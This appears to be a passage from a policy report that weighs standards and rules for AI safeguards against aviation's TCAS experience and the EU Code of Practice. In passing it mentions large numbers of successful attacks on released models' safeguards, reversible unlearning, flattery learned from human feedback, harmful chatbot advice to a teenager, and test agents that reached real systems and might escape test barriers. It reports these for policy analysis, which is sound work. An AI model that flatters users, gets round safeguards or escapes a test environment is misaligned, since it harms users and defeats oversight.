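An investigative board would still be useful. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily published a good deal in 2026, but a company with more to hide could publish nothing. The board should be able to demand records as well as witnesses, and an official should have to respond to its recommendations by a fixed date. In November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a bipartisan bill, which suggests that the idea has support beyond Markey's party.

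### Can an incident that hurts nobody change the law?

The 2026 AI incidents poorly fit political scientists' definition of a focusing event, because they caused little visible damage and officials learned of some only months afterward.

The AI incidents still attracted attention. A House bill to let the government shut down risky models appeared on July 23, ten days after the attack on Hugging Face peaked (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI safety caucus. Its founders said the breaches had "underscored the need for Congress to better understand these risks" (Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). California's announcement cited dozens of recent incidents.

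The response to an incident seems to have depended less on the damage done than on whose website was involved. The unprocessed visa applications were much less serious than the breach of Hugging Face, but according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), they prompted the task force's first "action". Part of the difference is that the task force did not exist in July, but officials also tend to take a problem more seriously when it affects their own department.

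Some of what followed the incidents had other causes. NIST had already held a workshop on managing AI incidents on May 14, with more than 400 participants, under a 2025 federal plan (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). People involved in negotiations over a bipartisan Senate safety bill told Semafor that the main motive for it was an Anthropic researcher's resignation (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). The bipartisan review board bill followed a series of technology outages. Public hostility to AI was also prominent in the midterm elections.

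OSHA had also started work before the Phillips explosion, but that disaster killed 23 people, so opponents could not easily call the danger hypothetical. Without casualties, pressure for change may build only through repeated AI incidents, as it did through repeated accidents involving poor crew coordination.

House Democrats promised investigations and new rules at the December hearing and expected to begin in January. It is too early to say they have failed, since Congress took 16 months to pass a law even after the Cerritos collision.

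Lawmakers' response to AI incidents depends heavily on whether companies keep disclosing them. An air crash is public within minutes, but GovAI notes that people learned of the recent AI incidents only through independent research and disclosures by developers, breached companies and government evaluators. The White House responded to Anthropic's October report with a demand on the day it came out. If companies are penalized for voluntary disclosure but not for silence, they will disclose less, and lawmakers will have fewer incidents to react to.

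## Is there enough agreement on what works for AI safeguards to be standardized?

Experts agree enough on some AI safeguards for a regulator to specify them, mainly those that protect models from theft or govern how developers run and report tests. They do not agree on which safeguards reliably keep a model from causing harm, or on how much risk is acceptable. A regulator can require companies to investigate those questions and explain their decisions, but it can't yet specify what they should build.

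Before requiring a particular safeguard, a regulator needs a definition of the failure it should prevent and a test that predicts how well the safeguard will work in ordinary use. The regulator also needs a specification that other firms can build to, and people able to check the result. Among the older practices, airborne collision avoidance (TCAS) eventually came closest to meeting all of these requirements.

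### How engineers measured the benefit of TCAS

Midair collisions were too rare to show directly how well TCAS worked. By the mid-2000s airliners had about one per 100 million flight hours, according to Kuchar and Drumm. Engineers therefore studied near midair collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. They compared the probability of one with and without TCAS:

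risk ratio = probability with TCAS ÷ probability without TCAS

A ratio of 0.5 would mean that TCAS halved the risk, and a ratio above 1 would mean that it made flying more dangerous.

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory estimated the ratio by simulation. Engineers collected thousands of hours of radar data, picked out the close encounters and worked out how common different speeds, angles and climb rates were. A computer then generated new encounters with the same statistical pattern and ran each one twice, once with TCAS and once without. The simulation used the same certified software that real aircraft carry, along with models of how pilots react and how likely they are to see the other aircraft. The laboratory could run a million encounters in about three and a half hours.

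For European encounters between two aircraft with TCAS, the risk ratio was about 0.02 if both pilots followed its instructions and 0.23 if one pilot did not respond. So of 1,000 encounters that would end in a near collision without TCAS, about 20 would still do so if both pilots responded and about 230 if only one did.

Pilots often did not respond to TCAS as its designers had assumed. Lincoln Laboratory monitored flights around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006 and recorded 1,725 TCAS instructions to manoeuvre. When the instruction was to climb, only 13% of pilots responded as quickly and as strongly as the designers had assumed. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% moved the wrong way. Some of the pilots who moved the wrong way had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they could safely ignore the instruction. Crews in NASA's earlier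 simulator trials had responded in time, so even in aviation a good test overstated how well pilots would respond in ordinary use.

Engineers also used this method to judge a proposed change before anyone required it. After the Überlingen collision, European researchers proposed new software for reversing an instruction when one pilot disobeys. In simulated encounters where the change made a difference, it increased the vertical distance between the aircraft 92% of the time. It prevented a near collision in 22% of these cases and caused a near collision in 2%. Simulations also showed that TCAS should not be used on remotely piloted drones without further work, because the risk rose sharply if the pilot's response took more than 10 to 15 seconds to reach the aircraft.

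Congress required TCAS in 1987 without these figures, which come from simulations dating from 2004 to 2006. A government can therefore act before it has a precise estimate of the benefit, but Congress already knew what failure it wanted to prevent and what equipment to require.

### What counts as a failure in AI?

Failures of a general-purpose AI model are much harder to define than failures in aviation, where two aircraft 100 feet apart are too close whichever airlines they belong to. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can usually specify and limit the ways a system might fail, but that this does not hold for AI systems that do many kinds of work in open-ended settings.

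Developers mostly define danger by what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) objects that this leaves out circumstances such as who might attack and how. A model that can help design a weapon is more dangerous if many people have the materials and the motive to build one.

Many companies also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, but they choose different baselines. One may use its own previous model, and another a competitor's. If a company accepts a 10% increase in risk over its previous model, five releases that each add 10% will all pass, but together they will raise the risk by 61%. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where the FAA, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

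Some AI failures are easier to define. A company can say whether somebody stole its model, or whether an agent under test reached a real website. Rules could start with failures like these without waiting for a single measure of how dangerous a model is.

### Do tests predict what happens after release?

Developers rely heavily on capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do under test conditions. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers have made progress in predicting models' abilities but still struggle to infer real-world behaviour and harm from test results. A test may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than users later give it. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also alter the result.

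Other harms develop too slowly for a short test to catch. After a 16-year-old died by suicide in April 2025, chat logs showed that ChatGPT had given the teenager harmful advice in many separate conversations over several months. Few evaluations include a representative group of human participants, let alone follow them for months.

Tests of safeguards have similar limits. In a public competition, people found more than 60,000 successful attacks on released models from companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. This is strong evidence that determined attackers can get past current safeguards, but weaker evidence of how often an ordinary attacker would succeed, which also depends on the number of failed attempts.

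The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires evaluations to have "external validity", meaning that their results indicate how a model behaves outside the test. A developer may demonstrate this by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. This documentation is useful, but it does not establish how much the differences matter.

AI developers could borrow part of the method used for TCAS. The Code already requires them to compare a model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers have drawn out its full abilities, which resembles running each encounter twice. But they have no equivalent of the radar data, which would be a representative record of what users and attackers try. Developers hold much of this information in their usage records but disclose little of it. Attackers also change tactics when a safeguard stops them, so a risk ratio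 for AI misuse would go out of date much faster than one for TCAS.

### What could a specification contain?

The EU's Code is far more detailed about stopping theft of a model than about stopping harmful behaviour. Its security measures protect the model's parameters, the numbers a thief would need to copy to steal it. The developer must keep a register of every device that stores the parameters, encrypt those parameters with at least 256-bit security, review who has access at least every six months, and check the backgrounds of staff who could access them.

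The Code even describes the outside attackers that these measures should at least withstand: groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A security tester can try to imitate such a group. Companies may substitute other measures that achieve the same objective, which leaves room for better designs.

By contrast, the Code requires safeguards for preventing harmful behaviour to be "appropriate" and "sufficiently robust" against attack. It gives examples, such as filtering training data and monitoring what users ask, but doesn't specify how well any of them must work.

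The difference reflects the evidence. Ziosi and colleagues describe problems with each of the main methods:

- Filtering training data can keep a model from learning specialised scientific knowledge, according to early research, but works less well against general tendencies such as toxicity.
- Training on human feedback can teach a model to flatter users, because people tend to approve of answers they like.
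- "Unlearning" suppresses dangerous knowledge in most situations, but attackers can bring it back with further training or carefully chosen prompts.
- Monitoring systems can become less accurate as models and users' habits change.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that evidence on how well risk management works in practice remains limited. These methods may still be worth using together, but the evidence doesn't support a rule that prescribes any one of them as sufficient.

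### Who could check?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information and assess the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

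The lowest level already exists. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first examples. However, an audit of a frontier developer can become misleading within days or weeks because the company keeps changing its systems. The proposal therefore calls for findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

Finding enough independent auditors will be difficult. Tests that examine only a model's answers miss some risks, but companies worry that deeper access could expose their secrets. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. AI auditors could easily become this dependent, since only a handful of companies build frontier models. Researchers have suggested that governments could reduce this conflict of interest by paying auditors from a common fund or rotating them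 between companies.

The EU Code already allows for a shortage of qualified evaluators by making an exception for developers that can't find one. To use the exception, a developer must have searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

### Who decides what is "state of the art"?

European lawmakers tried to keep their rules from going out of date by referring to the state of the art rather than naming particular methods. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" (quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). The Code applies the same standard to safety frameworks, evaluations and risk modelling (working out how a model could lead to harm).

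The Code distinguishes state of the art from "best practice", which is whatever developers accept as the best available method. State of the art must go beyond that, to the "forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", but neither the Act nor the Code specifies who decides where the forefront is. There is no consensus on risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues compare two leading approaches. One estimates the probability and harm of chosen scenarios, while the other uses a network of linked probabilities to set risk thresholds. They conclude that researchers still have to settle basic questions about how to build and check such models.

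Developers have some grounds for claiming the leading role. They know their models best, and under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer's own innovation can advance the state of the art if it achieves equal or better safety more efficiently. Developers must justify their choice of method to the European AI Office if it asks. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a taskforce of signatory companies, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently.

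*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should not decide alone which methods are state of the art. It says a method becomes state of the art through scrutiny by a wider group that includes academics, civil society and independent experts. The paper proposes three criteria: a method must be technically feasible, its burden must be proportionate to its effectiveness, and outsiders must be able to verify it. The AI Office would then assess the evidence, with help from a scientific panel.

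They are right that developers shouldn't be the only judges, because a company has little reason to call an expensive method state of the art if it doesn't already use it. But wider discussion won't produce agreement by itself, and companies need to know what the law requires at any given time. The AI Office should make the final decision and publish its reasons. The Future Society's summary of the proposal (2026) recommends a public register of approved methods, which would help.

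The question now matters in practice. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave August 2, 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. US chemical companies have a similar open-ended duty to follow good engineering practice, but they can consult codes that engineers wrote over decades, while AI developers have much less to consult.

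### The case for waiting and the case for acting first

The collision-avoidance devices of the early 1970s show the danger of choosing a design too soon. They could detect only each other, so requiring them only on airliners would not have prevented the collisions at San Diego or Cerritos, where airliners collided with privately owned aircraft. If Congress had required one of these devices in 1971, airlines that had just paid for it would have had good reason to resist the better design that engineers demonstrated in 1974.

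Requiring AI unlearning by law could be a similar mistake, because developers could comply with a method that attackers know how to reverse. Worse, Ziosi and colleagues warn that fragile safeguards can create unjustified confidence and lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

But waiting can also do harm. Kuchar and Drumm report an estimate that, without TCAS, Europe would have a midair collision about every three years. At that rate, about two collisions would occur during a six-year delay, and TCAS could prevent most such collisions. For most AI safeguards, nobody can make a comparable estimate of the harm from delay, because of the same uncertainty that makes an early rule risky.

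Other industries often waited for a disaster before adopting safety rules. Brundage and colleagues note that the US began requiring approval before new medicines could be sold only after a toxic product killed more than 100 people in 1937. They hope AI can avoid that pattern, and aviation offers some encouragement. Industry leaders supported the first federal aviation law in 1926 because they thought aircraft could not reach full commercial potential without federal safety standards.

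The two arguments mostly concern different kinds of rule, so they conflict less than they seem to. The failures of the early 1970s are a reason not to require an unproven device, but they would not have been a reason to stop the FAA from making airlines record near misses. Similarly, a regulator can require AI developers to test their safeguards, keep the results and let outsiders examine them before anyone knows which safeguard is best. The FAA required crew training on much the same basis, although it failed to collect evidence that could have improved the courses.

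Process duties can still fail. One popular proposal is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may give a false sense of safety. Regulators should therefore challenge a safety case rather than treat its existence as proof that the model is safe.

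### What regulators could require now

The table gives a judgement on each safeguard, based on the evidence available in late 2026.

| Safeguard | Rule that seems justified | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protecting models from theft | Firm specification | The Code defines a minimum attacker and lists measures that inspectors can check |
| Keeping risky tests off the open internet | Firm specification | Test agents reached real systems in 2026, and inspectors can check a network connection |
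| Reporting how tests were run | Firm specification | The Code already lists what a report must contain |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Duty to test and explain the results | Tests do not reliably predict harm |
| Filters, refusals and monitoring | Duty to test them under attack and fix weaknesses | They help, but attackers still get through |
| Outside audits | Duty to allow a basic audit | Only the lower levels of assurance are feasible |
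| Unlearning | No duty to use it | Attackers can reverse it |
| A numerical limit on total risk | None yet | Developers have no agreed baseline or method of calculation |

Keeping tests off the internet would prevent the simplest mistake, which Anthropic made when a misunderstanding left a test environment connected. It would not prevent every escape, since a capable agent might find a weakness in the barrier between the test and the internet.

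Reporting rules could be quite exact. The Code requires developers to give the AI Office at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and to describe the tools and methods they used to draw out the model's abilities. It also suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most risks. These provisions would let another team repeat a test or notice that it was too easy, though they wouldn't settle whether the model is safe.

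Filters and monitoring are probably the best candidates for a firmer rule later. Developers could give auditors anonymised records of attempted misuse, including the attempts that failed. Auditors could then run a representative sample against a model with and without each safeguard, and repeat the test as attackers adapt. Several companies would have to share their records on the same terms, because one company's users may not be typical. A regulator could then base a minimum standard on the measured reduction in successful attacks.
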